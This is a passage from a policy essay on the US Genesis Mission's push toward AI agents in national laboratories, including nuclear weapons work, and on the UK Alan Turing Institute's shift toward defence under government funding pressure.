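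In October 2026, DOE published Genesis Agent Skills, the mission's own guidance on agents. It is a free package of instructions and workflows for AI coding tools, and researchers at ten national laboratories contributed to it, according to Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*. If a scientist asks a coding assistant to check a program for safety, the assistant can load the relevant instructions and follow them. ExecutiveGov (2026), a news site on US government contracting, lists AI safety, the evaluation and monitoring of agents, and multi-agent systems among the package's subjects.

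The package partly fills the gap in Trump's order by giving researchers methods for monitoring their agents, but it is only advice. It also helps researchers build larger systems of agents, and more of them will probably do so.

Several laboratories have built an AI platform called Osprey for particle accelerator operators. An operator might ask in plain language how the beam's position varied that day. Osprey finds the right measurements in the archive, writes and runs a program to analyse them, and returns the answer. According to Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*, Osprey began as one researcher's prototype and now runs at eight DOE facilities.

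In that example, the agent only reads data, and the operator decides what to do with the answer. But Berkeley Lab calls the platform a step toward autonomous operation, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a new grant for the project to fund a system that can "autonomously run and design particle accelerators". ("Super Intelligence" is now DOE's usual term for AI in general.) No mandate separated answering questions from running the machine, so no one had to change a mandate to move from one to the other.

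### Counting predictors and agents

The mission's grants are either Phase I, which are small and last nine months, or Phase II, which pay for larger teams over several years. By October 2026 there were 14 Phase II projects. DOE does not sort them by whether they use agents, so the following count is the author's own.

| Type of system | Number | Phase II projects |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive or design model | 7 | SPARC fusion reactor; RNA structures; particle physics calculations; AXIS (rare-earth extraction); enzyme design; quantum magnets; GridFM 2.0 (electricity grid) |
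| Agent | 2 | AI4HPC (scientific software); assistant for the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams |
| Agent that directs predictive models | 2 | MAESTRO (geothermal energy); MOAT-Core (particle accelerators) |
| Unclear | 3 | AXESS (microchips); quantum error correction; Prometheus (nuclear energy) |

In the predictive projects, people make the decisions. For SPARC, an experimental fusion reactor, researchers will train models that imitate slow physics simulations but run fast enough for the control room, so that operators can plan the next pulse sooner. In the AXIS project, a chemistry language model will propose molecules that might capture rare-earth elements, and laboratory experiments will test them. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* describes both projects. GridFM 2.0 appears in the first row because POWER's *The Genesis Mission* describes its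 predecessor, Grid FM, as an emulator that makes power-flow calculations 100 times faster.

AI4HPC is easier to classify because its software rewrites old scientific programs, runs the new version, checks the results and tries again. The researchers will check that the programs still give scientifically correct answers. They will also run each task with and without their system and compare the completion rate, time, cost and human interaction required. One of the researchers' aims is thus to reduce human involvement, which makes sense for anyone who has to translate thousands of lines of old code.

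MAESTRO combines both kinds of system. It aims to help engineers draw heat from deep rock by forcing water through fractures. A language model assigns work to other agents, which use predictive models to forecast how fractures will spread, how the reservoir will behave and whether the work might cause an earthquake. When the forecasts are too uncertain, the language model chooses new simulations, runs them on a supercomputer and learns from the results. Engineers receive its advice through a chat program. The project's abstract, published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), also describes several checks on the system, including one that scores its reasoning against the laws of thermodynamics.

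The public descriptions of the three unclear projects fit either type of system. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), AXESS is meant to cut chip design time from months to minutes. That could involve a fast design model, an agent or both. Penn State, a partner in Prometheus, says only that Idaho National Laboratory leads the project and that it was the first to win a Phase II award.

The table probably understates the number of projects that use agents. DOE's announcements describe most projects in a sentence or two, and the short description of AI4HPC does not mention agents, although the project's abstract makes them central. The full proposals for some of the seven predictive projects could also include agents. If all seven are classified correctly and the three unclear projects use agents, the split will be seven to seven.

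The Phase I projects suggest the same thing. PNNL lists 45 that it takes part in, and only six of their titles mention agents. Three more mention autonomous work, including the operation of small nuclear reactors. Most of the others concern subjects like clouds, river flow, minerals and nuclear waste, where a good prediction is valuable in itself. Titles are weak evidence, because a project on clouds can use agents even if its title doesn't mention them.

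Much non-agentic work has therefore survived in the Genesis Mission because it is useful. Gil told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in February 2026 that the best problems for AI have "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as it grows and receives more data. That is a criterion for predictive models, and he offered successful teams more computing power. A model that imitates a fusion simulation can run thousands of times faster than the original, and engineers want that speed whether or not an agent is involved.

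A useful predictive model can still become part of an agent. MAESTRO's coordinator would be of little use without the predictive models it directs. A laboratory that counted only individual models would find many non-agentic ones in MAESTRO, but the system as a whole is an agent.

One Phase I project closely resembles Bengio's Scientist AI. Sandia Lab News (2026) describes an AI reasoning framework that would help scientists design experiments, compare models and test theories against evidence. It uses Bayesian methods, which update the probability of a theory as evidence arrives. In that description, scientists still make the decisions. Yet the project is called Agent Bayes and is based at Sandia, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Much the same idea attracted Canada and Germany as an alternative to agents, but it evidently also fits into a programme that promotes agents,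 at a laboratory that would have obvious military uses for it.

### Gil's case for agents in research

At Brookhaven, Gil said, "AI is a tool, and computing is a tool in that context." He sees the purpose of the mission as better science, and he denied that he and his colleagues were doing this because they were "AI lovers". In *Darío Gil*, an interview with Nuwer (2026), he compared AI and quantum computers to the telescope and the microscope, which let scientists see what they could not see before.

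Gil uses "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky, who meant something that leaves the action to a person. Gil includes "agentic workflows" that take over a long chain of scientific tasks, and he told Nuwer that the new systems would "learn, adapt, reason and experiment". Unlike a telescope, which an astronomer has to aim, a closed-loop laboratory can choose its own next experiment. Gil's usage is ordinary, since people call many automatic machines tools, but a charter that committed a laboratory to "AI as a tool for science" would allow almost everything in the Genesis Mission.

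The practical case for agents is strong. A particle accelerator can have up to a million control variables, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. The knowledge needed to run one is scattered across logbooks, manuals, old programs and the memories of staff who will retire. An agent can search the logbooks, manuals and programs in minutes. At the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams in Michigan, researchers expect an automated assistant to free hundreds of hours a year for experiments. MAESTRO, which can choose its own simulations, illustrates Gwern's point that agents learn more from the same resources.

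Many of these agents also work in a confined setting. An agent that tunes an accelerator has a narrow task and a machine with known operating limits, much like the specialised drug-discovery robot that Bengio and his co-authors thought people might operate safely. The argument that confinement makes an agent safe is weaker for geothermal wells, where a mistake could cause an earthquake, and for nuclear reactors. It is weakest for a general research agent that can write programs and order experiments in any field, because nobody can list its possible mistakes in advance.

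Gil's other argument is competition with China. *The Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says China matches or leads the United States in some areas of scientific publishing, research facilities and AI-enabled discovery. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes Gil as saying that time is the only thing "we don't have a luxury on". US officials made a similar case about Japan when they expanded military AI research in the 1980s.

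The more people slow the work down, the more a race favours agents, and this matters more when the target speedup is large. Suppose a materials laboratory needs 100 hours for each round of experiments, and its scientists spend five of those hours reading the results and choosing the next sample. If machines did everything else instantly, a round would still take five hours, so the laboratory could work at most 20 times as fast. To go 100 times as fast, it would have to cut the scientists' time to one hour or less per round.

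The mission's official target is only to double productivity. In this example, the laboratory could do that by cutting the machine work from 95 hours to 45, with its scientists still making every decision they make now. But Gil has spoken of accelerating research a hundredfold, and Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission Projects* gives the same figure for a team of agents that will propose and test new materials in a robotic laboratory. At that speed, people could still approve experiments in large batches, so they would control the plan but not each step. A non-agentic laboratory could promise to double productivity, but it would have a much harder time competing for money against a promise of a hundredfold speedup.

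The four Phase II projects that clearly involve agents deal with geothermal energy, particle accelerators, rare isotopes and scientific software, and none is a weapons project. A civil clause would have allowed all four, and a government with no interest in weapons might have funded them for the same reasons.

### Money and the argument in Congress

In the July competition, 168 awards went to universities, 87 to national laboratories, 19 to companies and four to nonprofits. Selection did not guarantee payment, because DOE still had to negotiate terms with each team. On 8 October 2026, DOE added 12 Phase II projects, worth a combined US$159 million, and six Phase I projects, which brought the first-year total to 297. UA.News, citing *Science News*, puts spending on these awards at US$434 million.

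One nuclear energy project, apparently Prometheus, receives US$60 million over three years. If the US$434 million includes that award, about US$215 million remains for the 284 other projects that are not among October's 12, or roughly US$760,000 each. Nearly all of these projects have nine-month grants. Teams with so little time must soon impress whoever awards the next grant, and they will notice which methods the department promotes.

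Much more money has come from elsewhere. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than US$5 billion, and that companies have committed US$2.5 billion worth of computing power, access to models and similar help. The companies' contribution gives them a say in what the laboratories can do, since a laboratory that relies on donated access to commercial models will tend to use whatever those companies are developing.

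For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the White House requested US$1.2 billion for DOE's office for AI and quantum computing, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A November draft from the Senate appropriations committee would allow at most about US$467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. As of 24 November, Congress had not passed a final budget, and a temporary measure was keeping DOE at its 2026 funding level until 11 December.

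Critics also object to where the money comes from. DOE announced US$293 million for the open competition in March 2026. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that this was not new money. He believes DOE took it from the research budgets of its other programmes, relabelled it and made those programmes compete to get it back, but he does not document this. Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

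If Lockwood is right, what he describes matters more for non-agentic research than the total does. A scientist who once had an ordinary grant to model clouds would now have to apply to a programme that supplies agent software and promises to transform research with AI. Comparing each DOE programme's research budget before and after March 2026, with the Genesis money shown separately, would do much to settle the dispute.

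Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the competition but told Liu that he worried about Trump's proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 55 per cent, from about US$8.8 billion to US$4 billion. The foundation replied that its work and DOE's complement each other. Gil wants Congress to spend more on research generally, which fits his view of AI as a tool for science but is hard to reconcile with the budget of the administration he serves.

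Gil also wants a law, and said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission would need a bipartisan statute to survive changes in politics. An executive order cannot create new funding or legal powers, and the next president could revoke this one. A statute would last longer, and legislators could use it to add what Trump left out, such as an independent reviewer, published reports on what the agents do, or a share of the budget for models that only predict. They could also copy section 1 of the order, which would make building AI agents a purpose set by Congress for the national laboratories.

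## Nuclear weapons laboratories in the Genesis Mission

Three of the 17 national laboratories in the Genesis Mission (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain US nuclear weapons. They also do civilian research, often with the same computers and sometimes the same people. If a laboratory working on non-agentic AI joined the mission, it would therefore share machines and data with weapons designers.

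### One department for science and warheads

The US government has kept nuclear weapons and civilian science together since 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories. DOE inherited both in 1977. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, now runs the weapons work. The NNSA maintains and modernises warheads, tries to stop nuclear materials from spreading, and sends out emergency teams after a nuclear accident or attack.

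Computing links the laboratories' weapons work to their open science. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, so weapons scientists depend on simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether ageing warheads still work. The NNSA has therefore bought some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including El Capitan at Livermore. El Capitan's unclassified companion, Tuolumne, has the same components and is reserved for open science. According to the Department of Energy, one Genesis team is using Tuolumne to design proteins that could capture rare-earth elements.

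In Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Bahrad Sokhansanj, who used to work at Livermore, says it makes sense for the Department of Energy (DOE) to run the mission because it already has the laboratories and computers. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) describes a system that connects DOE's data with that of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) says the two will also combine models, agents and experiments under "shared governance".

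The weapons laboratories already share software with civilian researchers. Los Alamos developed URSA, a set of agents that plan research, write and run programs, search the literature and revise hypotheses. Scientists have used URSA to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments, and the mission's shared platform now includes a version of it. Sandia is contributing MALA, which predicts the electronic structure of materials.

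The weapons laboratories also lead many civilian projects. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). Sandia is also a partner in the reactor project Prometheus, which the Department of Energy now describes as a system of agents that coordinate engineering, licensing and construction.

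Livermore leads ten projects and takes part in 19 others. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, calculates that nuclear weapons activities account for about 89 per cent of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027, and infers that most of its AI work must concern weapons too. The budget doesn't prove this, because weapons money also pays for facilities with civilian uses, such as the National Ignition Facility, where physicists study fusion. But even a Livermore chemist working on rare earths is employed by a laboratory that depends on the NNSA for most of its money.

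### What the NNSA wants from AI

The Department of Energy (DOE) published its 26 challenges in February 2026. Scientific American counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. The classification below uses the descriptions in DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*.

| Challenge | What the AI would do | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergencies | Combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports to estimate risks during a crisis | Predictor |
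| Historical records | Turn old reports, drawings and photographs into data for searches and simulations | Data processing, no agent |
| Experiments | Plan and schedule experiments, and steer them while they run | Agent |
| Weapon design and production | Improve designs and manufacturing together, using models of the physics and the factory | Agent that directs predictive models |
| Nuclear proliferation | Search satellite images and other data for suspicious activity and prepare evidence for analysts | Predictive models and agents |
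| Safety rules and production | Read safety requirements, automate safety analyses, write work plans and run simulations | Agent |
| Nuclear forensics | Estimate where nuclear material or bomb debris came from | Predictor |

Four of the seven challenges involve agents. The magazine did not count an eighth NNSA challenge, on materials for nuclear weapons, which contains one of the clearest requests for agents in the document. DOE wants automated agents to invent and test new ways of purifying plutonium and show scientists only the best options. It expects this to reduce months of work to days.

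DOE also plans to have people supervise these systems, with approval gates for experiments, oversight of the design process and auditable records. The weapons programme's written plans contain more specific controls on agents than the executive order that launched the mission, which does not require human approval.

By July 2026 other federal agencies had joined the mission and the list had grown to 33 challenges, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. In one new challenge, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the NNSA will use "agentic workflows" to design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). All the agencies will use the platform that the Department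 of Energy built. In the revised list, in *Genesis Mission*, the Department of Energy predicts that weapon components and systems will take months instead of years to develop.

DOE rewrote several of the older challenges at the same time. In the February version, the system for nuclear emergencies only combined information and estimated risks. The July version adds agents for semi-autonomous drones and robots that would survey contested areas and take samples.

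The revised plutonium challenge no longer contains the word "agents", but the system will still invent and test purification methods and show scientists only the best ones. Anyone monitoring the programme by searching for that word would wrongly conclude that DOE had dropped the agents.

DOE also merged the challenges on records, experiments, weapon design and safety rules into one. In the new text, DOE promises human supervision and keeps weapons professionals responsible for "high-consequence technical judgment". The text does not mention automated safety analyses, but the NNSA may still be working on them.

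FedScoop reports that the Defense Department is on track to commit more than US$200 million to the Genesis Mission in fiscal year 2026 and more than US$1.3 billion in 2027. If Congress approves the 2027 sum and adopts the Senate's draft limit for three DOE offices, the Pentagon will spend nearly three times as much on the mission as those offices do. Some of this money may go to work that the Pentagon would have funded anyway. Emil Michael, its research chief, named quantum computing and biomanufacturing among his interests. Even so, the Pentagon may soon have the most money to offer a laboratory seeking a large grant from the mission.

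### From a request for information to Aires Tide

The NNSA began looking for AI suppliers on 1 December 2025, one week after Trump signed the order, by issuing a request for information. Agencies use these requests to learn what outsiders could provide before deciding whether to buy anything. NNSA (2025) invited AI developers, cloud companies, universities, and think tanks to reply by 23 January 2026. It asked about building and running AI on classified systems, preparing data for training, and improving models.

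In the same announcement, the NNSA listed faster nuclear weapons development and better work against proliferation among its aims. It also wanted partners to help it develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". DOE's civilian consortium for scientific models has a similar goal, so a company or university could offer much the same technology to both the NNSA and the consortium.

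Six months later, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that it had developed using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The three weapons laboratories worked on it with the NNSA's Kansas City site, using the Venado and El Capitan supercomputers for the design. In May 2026, scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet (nearly 10 kilometres) in two flight tests at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The NNSA called both tests successful and said it would use the data to improve future systems.

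The NNSA claims that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Its announcement gives no costs, no start date and no details of the conventional project used for comparison. If development ran from Trump's signing of the order to the May flights, it took about six months, and by the NNSA's ratio traditional development would have taken about three and a half years. Both estimates would be longer if the work started earlier.

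It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI, since 3D printing alone can make a prototype much cheaper by removing the need for special tools and moulds. A fair test would compare the same vehicle, printed the same way, designed with and without AI. The announcement doesn't mention agents, so Aires Tide is better evidence of the mission's move toward military work than toward agents.

The NNSA called the vehicle "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". The White House had promoted the mission mainly as a way to speed up science, and DOE did not choose the winners of its first open competition for civilian researchers until July. The weapons laboratories had an advantage because they already had the computers, the factory and engineers used to working together.

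In October 2026 Sandia appointed Rob Leland as its first chief AI officer, responsible for AI across the whole laboratory, including its civilian projects. He had run the laboratory's Nuclear Deterrence Systems Center, where he directed work on using AI to design weapon components. ExecutiveGov's *Sandia Names Rob Leland Chief AI Officer* reports that he wants to turn the capability behind Aires Tide into a program of record, a program with its own regular place in the budget. His other priorities are to make Sandia's support services more productive and to improve its employees' experience with AI.

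### Human decisions and public oversight

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, sees AI in weapons work as the next step in a long history of computing. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American. He describes uses ranging from correcting the grammar of a policy memo to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, which he says nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants. The magazine places the Genesis plans somewhere between these two extremes.

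Weapons designers have used computers since the 1940s, and a faster simulation of an ageing warhead continues that practice. The plutonium agents are a bigger change because they will choose which methods to try, whereas older computers ran calculations that scientists had chosen. For example, the agents might test 200 methods and show scientists the best three. The scientists would still make the final decision, but the agents would already have rejected 197 options. If they rejected a safer method because it was slightly slower, the scientists might never find out.

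Tri-Valley CAREs has a different worry, that the public will be unable to check what happens inside the laboratories. Residents and watchdogs rely on environmental reports, safety analyses and cleanup records. They will learn less from those documents if staff make more decisions with classified data, private companies' software and the output of internal models. Livermore has not disclosed the budgets of its ten Genesis projects, the facilities they will use or their connections to classified work.

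Tri-Valley CAREs is especially concerned about safety reviews. A model that misses a hazard or relies on an outdated record could leave workers with the wrong protective equipment. Human review, which the NNSA could cite as a safeguard, is less careful when managers want work to move faster, and DOE complained in February that existing safety procedures were too slow. The group wants written rules on when staff may use AI, independent testing of the systems, and clear responsibility for mistakes. So far it has identified risks but has not documented any accidents, which secrecy would make harder to discover.

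Lin and the watchdogs could both be right. Human experts might make every important decision in the weapons programme, and outsiders might still be unable to tell whether those decisions were good.

Sokhansanj is more concerned about the February challenges outside the NNSA's eight. He told Scientific American that particle accelerators and advanced factories have other applications, and the magazine notes that an accelerator can help reveal how particles behave inside a weapon. DOE's descriptions of these challenges partly support him, since at least five of them mention national security, including those on critical minerals, microchips and autonomous laboratories.

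Dual use alone is a poor reason to call research military, because most of physics would then count as military. Sokhansanj does not make that claim. He suggests that DOE use some of the mission's resources for cybersecurity and for countermeasures against dangerous discoveries. This would help protect results from thieves and foreign governments, but it would not keep them from the NNSA, which has lawful access to the same platform.

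### A non-agentic laboratory on shared machines

Three of the seven challenges in the February table needed no agent, so a laboratory forbidden to build agents could have worked on them. Nuclear forensics is the closest to what Bengio wants Scientist AI to do. Suppose a nuclear bomb explodes, nobody claims responsibility, and a model gives a probability of 0.9 that the material came from a certain country. If the model is well calibrated, the material will have come from somewhere else in about one in ten such cases.

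Scientist AI has no goals and can't act, but a president might go to war partly because of its answer about who was behind a nuclear attack. DOE wants faster attribution to convince adversaries that using nuclear material against the United States will lead to "decisive American retribution". Lin warns that many people treat AI as an oracle, which would be especially dangerous when officials are assessing an attack. A system that gives honest probabilities is one of the better remedies for that mistake. Its honest probabilities would therefore make Scientist AI attractive to the NNSA as well as to safety researchers.

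A laboratory that refused such work could still end up contributing to it. Suppose it trains a model to predict where large metal castings will crack, so that manufacturers can build better wind turbines, and then puts the model on the Genesis platform. Large castings are a bottleneck in weapons production, according to the July list. An NNSA engineer could then put the model in an agent loop that designs castings for weapons, even though the laboratory itself had neither built an agent nor worked on a weapon.

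Separating the El Capitan and Tuolumne computers helps keep secrets inside the weapons programme, but it does not stop the programme from using open research. A weapons scientist can copy a published model onto a classified machine, probably without the people who trained it ever finding out.

NNSA plans to install two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). Their NVIDIA technology supports both scientific simulations and agents, so a predictor and the agent that uses it could run on the same hardware.

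LawZero's planned computing site in Canada would free it from having to ask a weapons agency for computing time, but would not give it control over models it had already released. Its licence could forbid military use and agent loops, but LawZero could not inspect a classified machine for violations. To keep a model out of weapons work with any confidence, LawZero would have to keep the model on its own computers and decide who could use it. That would be hard to reconcile with its aim of making advanced AI a global public good.

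## The Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence

A minister openly told the Alan Turing Institute in London, a publicly funded AI laboratory, to change its priorities. Canada and Germany, by contrast, have not publicly asked LawZero for military work, and the Genesis Mission included defence from the start. The Turing Institute is Britain's national centre for AI and data science, and an independent charity run by its own trustees and backed by more than a dozen universities. Nine months after the minister's letter, reviewers for its main public funder recommended that it adopt a single mission with defence and security at its core.

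The institute opened in 2015 under David Cameron's government and added AI to its remit two years later. Its researchers worked mainly on the environment, health and national security, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. It had therefore never promised to stay out of military research, and had no rule against building agents. Most of its work was civilian by habit, and a small defence team worked separately.

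### The £100 million grant

In 2024 a panel of outside experts gave the institute a fairly good report in a review for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which pays the core grant that later gave ministers their influence. EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. The panel saw clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). The panel recommended continued core funding, with conditions. It also backed the institute's plan to concentrate on defence and national security, the environment, and healthcare, Research Live (2024) reported.

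The most important condition was a change in governance. In a response published with the panel's report by EPSRC (2024), the institute said it had already updated and streamlined its constitutional documents to meet the requirement. A funder had persuaded an independent charity to change its constitution a year before any minister wrote to it about defence. Ministers would later use the same power, but this earlier use was probably a good one, since the institute's critics had wanted better governance for years.

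The new core grant was £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year. The institute's total income in the year to March 2024 was £45 million, most of it from the government, and it had more than 400 employees, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). If that income were split equally across 400 jobs, the core grant would pay for nearly 180 of them.

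Ninety-three of the institute's employees signed a letter at the end of 2024 saying they had no confidence in its leadership. Jean Innes, the chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in March 2025 that the institute needed to concentrate on a few practical problems. A month later its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would continue only 22 of its 104 projects.

### Peter Kyle's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the cabinet minister for science and technology, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr. He asked the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, to redirect its other work to the same ends, and to appoint executives with the background to lead the change.

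Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, reported that Kyle acknowledged the institute was independent but argued that its reliance on public funding obliged it to give citizens value for money. He said it should keep receiving what it needed to carry out its current reforms. But further investment would depend on the "delivery of the vision" in his letter, and the government might review the longer-term funding arrangement as early as the following year.

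The letter also made defence the safer choice for anyone planning a research career at the institute. Kyle promised to maintain the government's defence and security research funding there for three years, place more defence and security staff inside the institute and supply new research problems. Health and environmental researchers received no such promise, and their core funding might come under review within a year. The five-year grant was only about a year old, but the institute's leaders already had to think about what would happen when it ended, so the government could influence them without cancelling it.

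Kyle wrote that the reforms should reduce the institute's dependence on government money from the 2026–27 financial year, but this aim fits badly with his others. Charities and companies may pay for research on disease or weather, but the British state is the main buyer of British defence research. A shift to defence could replace one kind of government money with another and leave the institute just as dependent.

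Kyle wrote shortly after Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted a NATO target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that could go to security-related investment outside the core defence budget. When the BBC asked whether the institute's funding would count, Downing Street replied only that the 1.5 points would include investments in the "overall resilience of our society". Such a target gives governments some reason to describe research as security work, but there is no evidence that this influenced Kyle.

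### The complaint and the institute's reply

In August 2025 a group of employees complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They alleged that the institute's leaders had misused public money, failed to deliver the charity's mission and allowed a toxic culture. They also warned that the institute might collapse because Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding. Around 50 people had already learned that they might lose their jobs.

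The institute told Civil Society that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint to UKRI had found no concerns. UKRI said it had passed that complaint to the institute's whistleblowing team because the institute was a separate legal entity. That legal separation did little to prevent a minister from changing the institute's research programme.

Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress*, predicted in UnHerd (2025) on 14 August that the institute would resist government pressure to change its focus. He pointed out that ministers did not choose its chair or chief executive and had no say in its strategy. He believed that both leaders had told staff they would not change the focus, and that they were playing the government and EPSRC off against each other until everyone lost interest.

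The next day, Gurr and Innes published their reply to Kyle. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that they said they had a duty to help protect the country and promised to "step up" defence work. Environmental and health research would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. In a letter quoted in the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, Gurr said that defence should not be the "sole focus", but that the institute had already set up a senior working group of government officials and its own staff. The whistleblowers called the response "performative".

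Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. She said the reorganisation was ending and the institute needed a new leader for the next stage. Kyle had asked for new executives, but many of the staff who opposed his plans had too, so her departure cannot be attributed to him alone. Kyle changed jobs in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, and Liz Kendall succeeded him.

The policy continued without him. On 18 September the science minister Patrick Vallance told Parliament that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The next day, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, Vallance described the institute as an independent organisation that was handling its consultations on the cuts internally. Both answers could be accurate if the government set the direction and left the trustees to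 decide which projects and jobs to cut.

### What the letter changed

That autumn the institute announced that it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. Girolami's plan from April, three months before Kyle's letter, already implied ending 82 projects, so most of the reduction had another cause, or at least an earlier one, and some of the 78 projects had finished. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* nevertheless presents the reduction as a result of the letter.

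Kyle had more influence over what replaced them. The trustees commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the institute could support the government's ambitions in defence, security and intelligence. The institute began a mission to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyber attacks, and planned closer partnerships with the armed forces and security agencies. The best way to measure the letter's effect on civilian research would be to compare the 22 projects chosen in April with those that survived the winter.

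Civilian work continued. In January 2026 the institute was running a project to help councils decide which roads and other infrastructure to repair first, using photographs and video. Meta gave US$1 million for fellows to build AI for public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. The gift was less than a twentieth of one year's core grant, so it did little to reduce the institute's dependence on government funding.

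### What the trustees could do

Kyle had only one of the three means of influence described earlier, which was money. His letter had no legal force, and he could ask for new executives but not appoint them. Chalmers was right about these limits and misjudged only how much they mattered.

He also argued that the 2017 law that created UKRI prevents ministers from interfering in its funding decisions once they have approved its strategy. This overstates the protection. The law expects ministers to leave judgments on individual research proposals to experts, but they still set UKRI's budget and can attach terms to it. They can also influence a national institute's core grant much more easily than a single professor's application, because choosing national institutes is plainly a matter of policy.

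English charity law gave the institute's trustees the power to refuse. Trustees control a charity's work and must pursue its own purposes in the way they judge best for it. They may not carry out a minister's policy just because he wants them to. The trustees could have told Kyle that the institute would continue its work on health and the environment, looked for other funders and accepted a smaller institute.

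But the trustees had no way to penalise him for that choice, and their duty to protect the charity worked partly in his favour. A trustee who rejected the government's terms would have had to explain how the institute would replace most of its income, and what would happen to the staff if it could not. Agreeing to more defence work while preserving some civilian research was defensible under the same law that allowed them to refuse.

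Charity law does not treat military work as improper, since Parliament lists promoting the efficiency of the armed forces as a charitable purpose. However, a charity can pursue only the purposes in its own constitution, and a research charity normally has to make its useful findings public. That requirement could become a serious limit if the institute moved much further into classified work. If most of its results were secret, the trustees would find it hard to show that the public was benefiting from the research itself and not only from the government's use of it.

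By early September 2025 the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case on the Alan Turing Institute, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). In its account of a dispute at another charity, Sentebale, the Commission explained that such a case examines whether trustees have fulfilled their legal duties, and that its role as regulator is not to adjudicate or mediate. Turing employees could therefore ask it to examine how the trustees had handled money, staff and complaints. But the Commission had no power to decide whether Britain needed an AI institute for defence, and employees could not expect it to restore a health project. Even a finding against the trustees might only have led to new trustees who agreed with Kyle.

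### UKRI's review and the new leadership

In April 2026 UKRI published the conclusions of a midterm review of the institute. Its panel recognised "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were not yet satisfactory. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel recommended:

- a clear mission with a single purpose, centred on national resilience, security and defence
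- stronger and more open governance, including how the institute chooses its priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- more contact with important stakeholders, and seats for them on the board
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC

The 2024 panel had supported defence, the environment and health together. Two years later, the same funding agency was promoting a mission centred on defence. The review's recommendation closely matched what the government had asked for nine months earlier, and UKRI accepted it. UKRI calls the review independent, and the outside experts may well have reached this view for themselves.

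"Strategic alignment" is also an awkward test for a body that is supposed to be independent. A group that produced excellent health research would score badly if ministers had made health a lower priority. Under this test, the institute must follow the government's priorities to pass its next review, so a minister no longer needs to write letters to influence its work.

The proposal to give stakeholders seats on the board might add control over appointments. UKRI did not name the stakeholders in its statement. Seats for universities and patients' groups would broaden the institute's outlook, whereas a seat for the Ministry of Defence would give it a vote on research it wanted to buy.

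UKRI said it would work with the institute's incoming chief executive to produce a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would then examine. By 11 May, George Williamson had left His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC) to join the institute, apparently as that chief executive. He had run HMGCC, which builds specialist equipment for national security. Kyle had asked for leaders with relevant experience, and Williamson's move gave the institute one without any minister needing the power to appoint him.

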